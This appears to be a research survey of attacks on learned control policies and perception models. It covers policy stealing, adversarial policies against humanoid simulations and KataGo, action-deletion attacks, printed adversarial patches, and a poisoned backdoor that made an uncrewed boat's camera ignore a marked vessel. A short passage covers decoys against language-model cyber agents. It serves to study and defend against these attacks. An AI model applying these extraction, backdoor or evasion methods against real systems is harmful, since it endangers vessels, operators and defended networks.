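A copied policy can perform as well as the original while choosing different actions. A copy of a boat's policy might guard the strait as well as the original but turn east where the original turns west, which would make it useless for planning a lure. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures both accuracy and fidelity. A copy is accurate if its expected total reward is within a small amount δ of the target's, and it has fidelity if the expected distance between their action probabilities, over the same situations, is at most a small amount ξ.

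The attacker in Chen and colleagues' study first works out which family of algorithm trained the target. For each of two games, CartPole and Pong, Chen and colleagues trained 250 policies, 50 with each of five algorithms, and recorded 50 action sequences from every policy. They then trained a neural network to identify the algorithm from the actions alone. Given 200 actions from CartPole, it was correct 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. It identified PPO in 99 percent of cases but ACER in only 54 percent.

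These figures may be too favourable because Chen and colleagues split the sequences at random, so sequences from the same policy could appear in both the training and test sets. When they changed the targets' training settings, average accuracy was still 78 to 80 percent. It fell to about 72 percent when they added a layer to the targets' networks.

The attacker then trains the copy by generative adversarial imitation learning, which uses two competing networks. One network, the copy, plays the game, and the other learns to distinguish the copy's play from the target's. The attacker trains the copy to be harder to distinguish from the target, and continues until it scores as well as the target.

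Chen and colleagues tested this stage only in CartPole, where the copy reached 100 percent of the target's score. For a PPO target, the divergence between the copy's action probabilities and the target's was below 0.05 in 97 percent of situations (0 means identical). A policy trained separately with the same algorithm behaved quite differently from the target. Knowing the game and the algorithm was therefore not enough to reproduce its behaviour, which is stronger evidence for the value of watching than anything in the earlier study. The choice of algorithm still mattered, since an attacker who used PPO to imitate an ACER target never matched its score.

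Chen and colleagues also report that copying helped with later attacks. In Pong, altered images fooled the target more often when the attacker had designed them on a model from the target's algorithm family. But they compared this model with models from other families, so part of the gain may come from knowing the algorithm rather than from having a copy. They describe the gain as significant but show its size only in a chart.

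In a further experiment, the owner had given the target a hidden mark of ownership by training it to take preset actions in five situations that do not occur in normal play. The copy scored as well as the target in normal play but did not reproduce the mark. Chen and colleagues present this as a success for the thief, but it is a warning for counter-AI, because an attacker needs the copy to reproduce this kind of rare, odd behaviour.

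### What the laboratory attackers had

Both studies gave the attacker much more than a drone could collect over a strait.

| Access | Behzadan and Hsu | Chen and colleagues | Drone's owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the target perceives | Yes | Yes | Only part |
| The target's reward | Yes | Yes | No |
| The target's environment, for practice | Yes | Yes | A rough simulator at best |
| Running the target at will | No | Yes | No |
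| Altering the target's observations | Yes | Only in later attacks | Only by staging real events |

The lack of rewards rules out deep Q-learning from demonstrations in its original form. Generative adversarial imitation learning does not need the target's rewards to imitate its behaviour, and Chen and colleagues used those rewards mainly to decide when a copy was good enough. But the copy must be run in some environment during training. If that environment is a simulator that gets the currents or the boat's momentum wrong, the copy may learn to compensate for conditions that do not exist in the strait.

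Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker who sees only part of the situation can work from that part alone. They did not test this approach, which would fail whenever the boat's choice depended on something the attacker could not see.

If the drone's owners captured a boat with its software intact, they would have query access much like that of Chen's attacker. But the boat's makers might well change the software once they knew of the loss.

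### Copying from less information

CartPole is a very simple task by current standards, and newer work covers more demanding robots and attackers with less access. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, still describes model extraction against such systems as limited compared with extraction of classifiers. It summarises one improvement, Stealthy Imitation, by Zhuang and colleagues, in which the attacker compares the copy's outputs with the target's and uses the differences to steer queries towards situations the target normally encounters. The attacker therefore needs less prior knowledge of those situations, but must still be able to query the target.

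*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) comes closer to pure watching. Its attacker sends the robot no queries while building the attack, and instead infers from recordings of safe behavior which conditions the robot avoids. A second model predicts which actions would bring those conditions about, and the attacker uses a stand-in policy to find changes to the observations that should produce such actions. In the boat example, the attacker would notice from the patrol record that the boat never goes near a certain reef, then look for false readings that would send it there. To carry out the attack, the attacker would still need some way to alter what the boat's sensors report.

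The attackers in these experiments all receive a record of the target's actions, but someone filming a robot sees only its movements. Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025), in *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, call this difference the "Physical Observation Gap". The camera and the policy run on different clocks, inertia and friction distort the commands, and the robot's ordinary movements hide small signals. A rudder command, for instance, may show up in a boat's course only seconds later, mixed with the effect of the waves.

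Amir and colleagues wanted to let owners recognise a stolen policy from outside. Many learned policies add some randomness to their actions. The owner replaces it with a sequence that looks random but comes from a secret key and is concentrated in a chosen band of frequencies. An auditor who has the key regenerates the sequence and measures how closely the robot's movements follow it. In the idealised case, the squared strength of this match at a given frequency is

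|*C*|² = SINR / (SINR + 1),

where SINR is the power of the hidden signal divided by the power of everything else at that frequency. If the two are equal, the result is 0.5. If the signal has a tenth of the power of the rest, it is only about 0.09.

In most of the tests, including one with a real wheeled robot under motion capture, detection stopped improving at about 1,000 decisions, which took that robot 50 seconds. Detection from camera video also worked well, but was tested only in simulation. The cameras had an unobstructed view throughout, which an observer at sea could not count on. The auditor also knew exactly which sequence to look for. A copier would have to reconstruct an unknown rule from the same kind of evidence, which is much harder, so the 50 seconds cannot be used to estimate how long copying would take.

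*A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much information can be lost when only part of a model's output is observed. It studies large models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. One of them produces 32 channels of output, of which a single-arm robot uses only 7. To tell watermarked movements from unmarked ones, the model's owner tries to work back from the movements to the random numbers the model started from. The owner scored 0.994 with all 32 channels and 0.775 with the 7 that the robot used, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Both scores relied on the owner's copy of the model, which an outsider would not have.

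An attacker may not need a copy of the policy. Some attackers train an attack directly against the target by trial and error, and others build it on a stand-in that they trained for the same task. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) tried the stand-in approach on five kinds of simulated robot-arm policy, using one fixed pattern of small changes to the camera images. In a task of moving a drinks can between bins, a pattern designed on one kind of policy reduced another kind's success rate to 1 percent, while random changes of the same maximum size left it at 72 percent. But in the easier task of lifting a cube, with the same pairing of policies, the attacked one still succeeded 93 percent of the time. The policies shared an image encoder design, which may have helped the attacks transfer, but Kalra and colleagues leave that question open. Where stand-ins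 work as well as they did in the can task, months of watching may add little, at least for an attacker who can tamper with the camera images.

### Defences against copying

Behzadan and Hsu proposed constrained randomisation, in which a policy chooses at random among actions that are nearly as good as the best one. The designer sets a limit, Ω, on the expected reward that can be lost in each choice. In the earlier example of the boat that avoids damage, turning was worth 4 and holding its post was worth 3. With Ω at 0.5, the boat always turns. With Ω at 1.5, it may do either, and if it chooses each half the time, it loses half a point on average. These losses add up over a patrol, so a limit on each choice does not by itself limit the total.

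They did not test the idea, and the algorithm as printed reverses the comparison, so it would allow the actions that hurt performance more and exclude those that hurt it less. Chen and colleagues also suggest more randomness, again without testing it. Their results show that some randomness is not enough, since the PPO target already chose its actions by probability and the copy reproduced those probabilities closely. An attacker who can run the target as often as it likes can also average out the randomness.

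A defender could also try to recognise probing. Chen and colleagues think imitation may produce unusual patterns of queries, but they note that their attacker is hard to detect because it uses only normal situations. An alert crew would be suspicious of six identical low passes by a drone, but would have nothing to notice if a camera on a fishing boat recorded the patrol without provoking it. Chen and colleagues also suggest training policies with a secret algorithm outside the known families, which would make identification harder for as long as the algorithm stayed secret.

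Watermarks have been tested much more, but they identify stolen policies and do not prevent copying. When the thief kept running the owner's software, Liu and colleagues recognised their mark every time with 16 test runs, in all four combinations of model and robot tasks, at a false-alarm rate set to 1 percent. When they trained a new policy on the marked policy's outputs, detection fell to chance, with scores of 0.504 and 0.508 for the two models. A less well-hidden mark partly survived, scoring between 0.74 and 0.87, because it left a regular pattern in the actions that the new policy learned. Amir and colleagues discuss this kind of copying as a threat to their own watermark but did not test it.

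The owner must also be able to examine the suspected copy or watch it operate. The owner can do neither if an opponent keeps a copy of the boat's policy on a computer ashore and uses it only to rehearse.

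## Experiments in defeating learned policies in games and simulations

Anyone who can play against a policy often enough can train an adversarial policy to defeat it, without copying it first. An adversarial policy changes the scene the victim observes, whereas the attacks on the pole-balancing program tampered with the observations themselves. The drone's owners could fly a simulated drone at a simulated boat thousands of times and reward the program flying the drone whenever the boat left its post.

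### Training an adversarial policy

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, described the method that later studies build on. Two players share an environment and act at the same time. The next situation depends on the current one, *s*, and on both actions, through a rule *T*(*s*, *a*<sub>α</sub>, *a*<sub>ν</sub>), where α stands for the attacker and ν for the victim. The victim is frozen, meaning that its policy π<sub>ν</sub> no longer learns. It may still choose at random between actions, but the odds in each situation stay the same. To the attacker, the victim is then part of the environment, like a tidal current. The two-player game becomes a learning problem for one player, with the rule

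*T*<sub>α</sub>(*s*, *a*<sub>α</sub>) = *T*(*s*, *a*<sub>α</sub>, *a*<sub>ν</sub>),

where π<sub>ν</sub> supplies *a*<sub>ν</sub>. The attacker's program does not need to know *T* or π<sub>ν</sub>. It acts, sees what happens, and receives a reward at the end of the game, positive if it won and negative if it did not. From these rewards it learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, over millions of steps.

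### Simulated humanoids

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that another group had trained for contests between two simulated robots. These policies had trained for at least 680 million steps by self-play, in which a policy plays against earlier versions of its opponent. Each attacking policy trained for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In one contest, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker won 47 percent of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86 percent without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

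Gleave and colleagues tested whether seeing the blocker caused these falls. They fixed the runner's reading of the blocker's position at a typical starting value, so the runner could not observe the blocker's movements. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner cannot see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

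The blindfold made the runner worse against the ordinary blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversarial one. The attack must therefore have worked through what the runner saw, although that information was accurate. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to cause the falls, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of games.

The method did less well in other contests. In sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls loses, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 percent of games, but against two other victims the attacker won less often than ordinary opponents did. It also did poorly against four-legged robots. These receive 15 numbers describing the opponent's joints, while humanoids receive 24, and Gleave and colleagues suggest that a policy is easier to attack when the attacker controls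 more of its input. Four-legged robots are also harder to topple, which may explain part of the difference. If they are right about input, a boat that registers a drone only as a position and a speed would be harder to confuse than one that processes a full video image.

Retraining the runner against its attacker reduced the attacker's wins to about 10 percent. A runner trained only against the attacker lost its ability to handle the ordinary blocker, while one trained against both kept most of its skill. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first had. But they won by lying in the runner's path and tripping it, apparently because the retraining had removed the easy ways to confuse it.

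### Beating a superhuman Go program

The humanoids were not very good at their games, which alone might explain why their policies failed. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023, first released in 2022) tested this by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program usually also searches, which means it examines possible continuations before it moves.

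The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its parameters. In every game, their program queried the network to predict KataGo's replies. They also had a full set of older KataGo versions, which its developers publish. A program learns little if it loses every game, so they trained theirs against weak versions first and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. A game ends when both players pass, and under the rules for computer Go, KataGo received no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. The adversary left stones scattered in those areas and got KataGo to pass before removing them. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while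 the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the attack against this protected version. The second adversary needed much more training, about 14 percent of KataGo's own, and found a weakness in how KataGo plays. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then captures the whole ring. A ring is no safer than any other group, and human players can easily see when one is in danger. But KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

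The second adversary also beat KataGo without the passing rule:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Search therefore made the attack less reliable but could not stop it at any practical speed.

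The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet it plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. A drone trained to defeat one boat's policy might likewise fail once a human operator took over the boat.

Wang and colleagues also tried the adversary, without further training, on two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player as weak as the adversary should never beat either program. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 percent of the time without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other people have since used the ring attack against several leading programs.

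### Defences for Go programs, and new attacks on them

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of the program's practice games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. This is a mild form of adversarial training, in which a model trains on the attacks it is supposed to withstand. By May 2023 the adversary won none of 50 games against a new network, even with KataGo searching only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computing power again, and it won 47 percent of games against that network with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

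Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against attackers that could train again after the defence was in place. The first used the same method with more than twice as much training. The second consisted of nine rounds in which the program trained against the latest attacker and a new attacker then trained against the program. The third was a program built on a vision transformer, a neural network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They tried this because KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, might judge large groups badly. They estimate that with enough search the transformer program plays at the level of the best humans.

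| Defended program | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
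| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which is new, the attacker gets KataGo to give up two stones for no benefit. This happens in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stops KataGo from taking a stone back, even though KataGo's input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

After nine rounds, the program usually beat every attacker it had trained against, provided it could search a little. But attackers could defeat it again by slightly changing the ring, such as its size or the stones inside it, although a human would find each version equally easy to handle. The original adversary won 2.5 percent of games against the vision transformer, without having trained against any program of that design. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause. They suspect self-play, in which a program only faces opponents that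 play as it does and so may never encounter a ring attack.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker had almost no success once the program searched 4,096 positions. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues think a program might become fully robust if researchers could produce a large and varied enough set of attacks to train it on.

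The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not apply to the networks available in 2026. At the time of those tests, no defence had stopped an attacker who was allowed to retrain.

### Attacks through a neutral third party

In the Go and humanoid studies, the attacker was the victim's direct opponent. An attacker facing a real drone boat might prefer to use something the boat has no reason to treat as hostile, such as a fishing vessel. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using the battle game StarCraft II and a driving simulator. Their attackers were units or cars that took no part in the victim's task.

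A neutral attacker cannot simply take the opposite of the victim's reward, because it does not know what that reward is. Peng and colleagues instead rewarded failures that an outsider can recognise, namely damage to the victim and delay to its task. During a game, the attackers see only part of the map, so a second network estimates how much each step contributed to the outcome. If a failed mission is worth 10 points, for instance, the network might assign 1 point to the first step, 7 to the second and 2 to the third. Its training penalty is

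(*R* − Σ<sub>i</sub> *M*<sub>i</sub>)²,

where *R* is the final result and *M*<sub>i</sub> is the estimate for step *i*. The penalty only requires the estimates to add up to the right total, and the network has to learn from many games which steps usually precede failure.

On four StarCraft maps, the victims' success rate fell from 95–100 percent to 10 percent or less. In the driving tests, it fell from 100 to 12 percent on a motorway and from 72 to 28 percent at a junction. These figures do not show whether the attackers confused the victims or just got in their way. A car with no part in anyone's task can block a junction without knowing another car's policy.

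On one further map, retraining raised the victims' success under attack from 0 to 80 percent but cut their success without an attack from 95 to 35 percent. A more elaborate training method, PATROL, kept success under attack at 82 percent in a simple one-against-one battle, but success fell to 38 percent when the attackers trained again and changed their numbers.

### Removing the victim's options

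An attacker might also remove one of the victim's options. For instance, a barge moored west of the boat would prevent its usual turn. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) studied this in small poker and grid games. Before the victim moves, the attacker may delete one of the victim's legal actions, and the victim does not know that anyone has interfered. The attacker learns by trial and reward which action to delete in each situation.

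In the largest poker game, the victim lost an average of 0.09 points per hand without interference, 0.63 when Kujur deleted actions at random, and 3.00 when the attacker chose which actions to delete. In a smaller version, Kujur made random and chosen deletions affect the same number of situations, and the victim still lost more than twice as much with the chosen ones. A grid game in which the victim had to reach a goal while avoiding a pursuer showed why the choice matters. Always deleting the move "up" had no effect, because the victim took another route, but deleting the most useful move at each point lowered the average score from 0.70 to −0.58.

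Kujur approximates the damage from forcing a particular action in situation *h* as

ρ(*h*) × [*Q*(*h*, *a*\*) − *Q*(*h*, *a*<sub>f</sub>)].

Here ρ(*h*) is the chance that the situation arises, *Q* is the total reward the victim can expect after an action, *a*\* is its best action and *a*<sub>f</sub> is the one it must take instead. Suppose the boat meets fishing traffic on 40 percent of patrols and loses 1 point each time it can't use its best response. The expected damage is 0.4 points. If it meets a fast vessel on only 10 percent of patrols but loses 6 points each time, the expected damage is 0.6 points, so an attacker who could interfere only once would choose the fast vessel. The formula leaves out the effect of one deletion on later situations. It also depends on the victim's *Q* values, which would be hard for outsiders to estimate.

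The largest losses in these experiments probably overstate the danger to a finished product, because both the victim and its opponent kept learning during the attack. In the smaller poker game, when Kujur applied the deletions only after training, the victim went from gaining an average of 0.05 points per hand to losing 0.58. When training continued during the attack, it lost 2.65. A deployed system whose policy no longer changes is closer to the first case. The attacker in the main experiments also controlled the game software and could see the victim's hidden card. With only public information, its deletions did less damage, but still clearly more than random ones.

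Training against small changes to actions addresses a milder problem than the removal of actions. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, train a policy to evaluate each action partly by the worst result that a small change to it could produce. A boat trained this way would evaluate a course of 270 degrees partly by the worst course between, say, 265 and 275. This might help with a faulty rudder, but not when a barge blocks the turn altogether. Kujur trained victims with actions missing at random, which reduced the loss from 2.45 to 1.82 points per hand. He suggests protecting the few situations where losing an option does the most harm.

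### Using a language model to design the attack

Adversarial training methods usually reward the attacker only for winning, which gives it little information about how to win. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, had the language model GPT-4o write more detailed rewards. In the sumo game, the attacker also earned points for staying upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing its opponent. GPT-4o proposed four rewards at a time, and the researchers briefly trained an attacker on each. GPT-4o then used the results to pick the best reward and write four more, and four rounds of this were enough. The attacker still learned its moves through ordinary reinforcement learning, and GPT-4o did not choose any of them.

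Across three humanoid games and three driving tasks, attackers trained with these rewards succeeded 51 to 87 percent of the time, 6 to 18 percentage points more than attackers trained with a strong human-designed reward. They outperformed the win-only method of Gleave and colleagues by a larger margin, but that comparison may be unfair. In the runner and blocker game, Jiang and colleagues report a 51 percent success rate for the win-only method, while Gleave and colleagues had reported 86 percent for the best of five training runs.

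A further stage of training, concentrated on critical moments, added another 3 to 7 points. To find these moments, Jiang and colleagues replaced some of the victim's actions with random ones and looked for when this did the most harm. In the runner and blocker game, random actions at arbitrary moments raised the victim's failure rate from 52 to 57 percent, while the same number at critical moments raised it to 79 percent. An attacker could do this only with a copy of the victim in a simulator, because they could not make an opponent's real boat act at random. The attacker also saw everything the victim observed.

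### Simulated air combat and drones

Simulations of military aircraft provide weaker evidence, because the opponents in them are often not trained to attack a particular policy. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) tests a learned policy for an uncrewed combat aircraft against eight variations of a scripted opponent. The policy did well overall but much worse under some conditions. A safety rule linked to the opponent's height affected the results most, and the paper suggests that the policy had learned to use this rule to win. If so, it had found a weakness in a fixed decision rule without being trained to look for one, and the advantage might disappear against an aircraft without the rule.

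*Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) simulates drones that must avoid other aircraft while an attacker alters the drones' observations. The paper suggests that the attacker could first copy a drone's policy from ADS-B broadcasts, which are unencrypted and give the position and velocity of the drone and the traffic around it. A collision-avoidance policy responds mainly to positions and velocities, so an eavesdropper might receive most of the policy's inputs.

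Of these experiments, the work by Peng and colleagues on StarCraft teams of eight to ten units comes closest to an attack on a swarm. The units are game pieces with simple moves, so the results are weak evidence about real aircraft.

### Unlimited rematches

The Go and humanoid attackers could play an unchanging opponent as many times as they needed. If each of the 20 million steps in the humanoid study took one second, an attacker at sea would need about 231 days of continuous encounters to match that training. The boat's owners would probably notice long before then and could change its software. The Go attackers also had an exact simulator, which the drone's owners lack.

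Gleave and colleagues reply that a frozen victim is realistic. Developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, because further training could introduce new faults. This answers only half of the objection, since opponents still would not get millions of encounters with a boat whose policy stays the same for a year.

Transfer is a better reply, because the attacker can hold the rematches against a different system. Wang and colleagues argue that someone could develop an attack on an open-source program and then use it on a closed one. People have done this successfully with the ring attack against FineArt, a closed program made by the Chinese company Tencent. But the automated adversary's success rate fell from 97 percent to below 10 percent against an unfamiliar program. The attack transferred most reliably when a person who understood the idea could adapt it.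 The programs also all played the same game, and most had learned it by similar methods, while boats from two different navies might have much less in common.

KataGo's history also suggests that ordinary contact with a system is unlikely to reveal such weaknesses. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before their automated search found it. A few dozen drone passes would be even less likely to reveal a comparable flaw. The drone's owners would have a much better chance if they could capture or buy a similar boat and test it at home.

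### Deceiving cyber agents built on language models

With software, getting a similar system can be as easy as downloading it. Some programs that break into computer networks, or defend them, use a language model to decide each step, such as which file to open next. If the model is public, both sides can study it without revealing their interest, whereas the drone's owners reveal theirs every time they fly past the boat. A defender can set up an isolated network with false files and decoy machines, run the model on it as often as necessary, and see which decoys it treats as real. The intruder's owner can run the same tests and adjust the agent's instructions until it ignores the decoys.

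Each agent's owner adds instructions, tools and a memory of earlier steps to the shared model, and can change all of these overnight. A decoy that works on the public model may therefore fail against the real intruder. The Go results are only an analogy, but they suggest that a decoy exploiting a general weakness, such as a tendency to trust any password found in a file, would carry over better than one that depends on exact wording. A decoy also has less to achieve than a Go adversary, because the defender gains if the intruder wastes an hour on a false machine or reveals itself by touching a file that no legitimate user would open.

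## Tests with physical objects and real sensor data

The attacks in the games and simulations took place inside a computer. Against a real boat, an attacker has to use paint, cloth, metal or radio signals, and the effect has to work despite distance, weather, changing angles and the boat's other sensors. Most physical tests attack the perception model and leave the policy alone, but even a boat with a good policy will not steer around a ship it does not detect.

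### Hiding a Jeep from a drone

In their RAND study, Zhang and colleagues considered an opponent who wants to hide one valuable vehicle from cameras, imaging radar and radio interception. For the camera tests, they drove a Jeep around a remote property, partly open desert and partly dense foliage, while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed adversarial patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. An adversarial patch is a pattern, usually colourful, that an attacker computes to interfere with a model. It covers only part of the scene, so an attacker can print it. The changes that made Szegedy's network classify images as ostriches were spread over the whole picture.

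Three detectors then searched the film, drawing a box around each object they found and naming it. All three used Faster R-CNN, a 2015 design, but each was trained on a different collection of overhead images. The researchers gave the attacker complete knowledge of the detectors. When they digitally pasted patches into the detectors' training images, detection rates fell to nearly zero.

The printed patches had much less effect. In footage filmed from a height of about 100 feet (30 metres), they made detectors split the Jeep into two objects. They stopped working above that height because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues give no success rates for particular heights. None of their detectors had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch, so the test mainly shows whether the detectors noticed an object in the right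 place.

An object twice as far away looks half as wide. With the same camera, a patch that works from 100 feet would have to be 250 times as wide to work from 25,000 feet, a plausible height for a surveillance aircraft. Such an aircraft would carry a longer lens, so the patch could be smaller, but Zhang and colleagues still expect an attacker to need patches at least the size of football fields. That might be possible at a fixed site but not on a moving vehicle. A defender can also run a detector on enlarged and shrunken copies of each image, since a patch designed for one size is unlikely to work at all of them.

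The 100-foot limit applies only to that camera and those patches. A sharper camera would see both the vehicle and the patch from further away. The study did not test infrared cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) or newer models that interpret images and text together, so its results do not carry over to them.

Zhang and colleagues also calculate that even a nearly perfect patch would not hide a moving vehicle from video. At 30 frames per second, a patch that works 99 percent of the time fails on average once every 100 frames, or every 3.3 seconds, which is often enough for software to track the vehicle. But the calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show the patch from almost the same angle, so the failures would probably come in clusters, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer between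 them.

### Radar images and recorded speech

Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects as it moves. It works at night and through vegetation. An attacker can change the picture by placing corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that show up as bright spots. Zhang and colleagues only simulated this, by adding the computed echo of a one-foot-wide reflector to existing radar images of military vehicles.

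The researchers scored the detector on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines finding a vehicle with naming it correctly. Reflectors on the vehicles reduced the score from 57 to 32, while reflectors at random places had no effect. After the researchers retrained the detector on images with reflectors, it scored 56. The attacker's advantage would last only until the defender retrained, and in the meantime the reflectors' bright spots would attract attention. A large enough reflector could probably hide a vehicle altogether, but it would hide it from human analysts too. Transmitters that add false objects to the radar picture would also deceive human analysts. Zhang and colleagues see no reason for an attacker with such a transmitter to use a signal that fools only the AI.

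Crude methods also worked well against a program that identifies people by their voices. The table shows the program's average accuracy on recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers.

| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Adversarial noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The comparison puts the adversarial noise at a disadvantage, because its designers built it to fool programs that transcribe speech. It could succeed every time against a transcription program that received the file directly. In one example, a person heard "we plan on retreating" and the program wrote "continue forward". But when Zhang and colleagues sent clips over a real radio link, the static was so strong that the program could not transcribe even the unaltered ones. They also cite a newer method that fooled speaker recognition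 in 70 to 100 percent of tests when the sound was played aloud, though such tests usually place the loudspeaker next to the microphone in a quiet room.

The study bases its distinction between possible and practical attacks on these results. An attack is possible if some altered input makes the model fail, and such inputs were easy to find in the digital tests. To be practical, it must also reach the sensor, work under conditions the attacker does not control, cost less than netting, static or some other ordinary method, and last long enough to be worth the effort. Once a defender has found an attack, retraining the model against that example is easy, and a software update can take only hours. Finding the attack may take much longer, because one that hides something sets off no alarm. The Jeep test supports the study's view that hiding attacks are rarely practical, at least for patches seen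 from the air. It is weaker evidence about a boat, whose camera may pass within a few metres of another vessel.

### An uncrewed boat that failed to see a ship

Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, attacked the Bauza, a working experimental uncrewed boat that the University of Plymouth operates. Its crew normally steers it from shore by satellite link, but if the link fails, a camera model takes over. The boat continues its mission unless the model detects an object, in which case it stops and waits. An attacker can therefore stop the boat by putting any real vessel in view. Making the boat hit something is harder, because the attacker has to hide an object from the camera.

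The researchers did this by poisoning the model's training data. They added a coloured pattern to some pictures of vessels and changed the labels, so that the model learned not to recognise a vessel with the pattern. Security researchers call such a hidden trigger a backdoor. The model behaved normally until the printed pattern came into view on another vessel. It then stopped recognising that vessel, and the boat ran into it. For the more dangerous tests, the team put the same software on a smaller boat and controlled the throttle manually.

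Walter and colleagues tested prints ranging from A4 to 2 by 1 metres. Larger prints worked from further away, and bright colours worked better than marine camouflage. The sun's position mattered a good deal. Salt and spray on the camera housing weakened both the attack and the model's ordinary vision. The paper gives no success rates or distances for these observations. It also describes a program for finding poisoned images, which caught 71 percent of them, and 88 percent of the images it flagged were poisoned.

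This is the clearest physical demonstration here, but the attacker had access to the training data before the boat went to sea. An outsider who only watched the boat would need a patch that works on an unpoisoned model. Walter and colleagues made one by repeated trial against the model, without using its internal parameters. In a rainy picture, the model detected a vessel with a confidence of 0.57, but it did not detect the vessel once the patch was added to the wheelhouse. They consider a physical patch one of the most likely attacks on the boat, because an attacker could prepare it on a different model. However, they applied this patch only digitally, and the Jeep test showed how much less effective a patch can become when printed.

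Subtler changes to the picture also fooled the model, but an attacker would need access to the camera feed while the boat was moving. Anyone with that access could probably take control of the boat in simpler ways.

Walter and colleagues also considered whether an opponent could copy the model by querying it. They thought this unlikely during operations, because only the shore crew sees the model's output and an outsider could not send the boat enough queries. But they noted, without testing it, that the boat's movements could reveal how it responds to different inputs, which is what the patrol drone's owners rely on.

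### Checking one sensor against another

The same team then built a system in which the sensors check each other. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, combined the Bauza's camera and radar with the AIS reports of nearby ships. Combining several sources in this way is called sensor fusion. A separate detector for each source finds contacts, meaning possible vessels or other objects, and gives each one a confidence between 0 and 1. Three checks then raise or lower that number:

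- whether another sensor also reports the contact;
- whether the positions agree;
- whether the details agree, for example whether a ship that claims to be a tanker gives a radar echo of the right size.

If *C*<sub>0</sub> is the detector's confidence, the final score is

*C* = *C*<sub>0</sub> + δ<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub> + δ<sub>2</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub> + δ<sub>3</sub>*s*<sub>3</sub>,

where *s* is +1 if the contact passes a check and −1 if it fails, and the developer chooses the size of each adjustment δ. The system cuts off any result below 0 or above 1. If every δ is 0.3, a false contact that starts at 0.8 and fails all three checks ends at 0. A real ship that starts at 0.5 and passes all three ends at 1. The system shows this score to the operator and does not block contacts itself.

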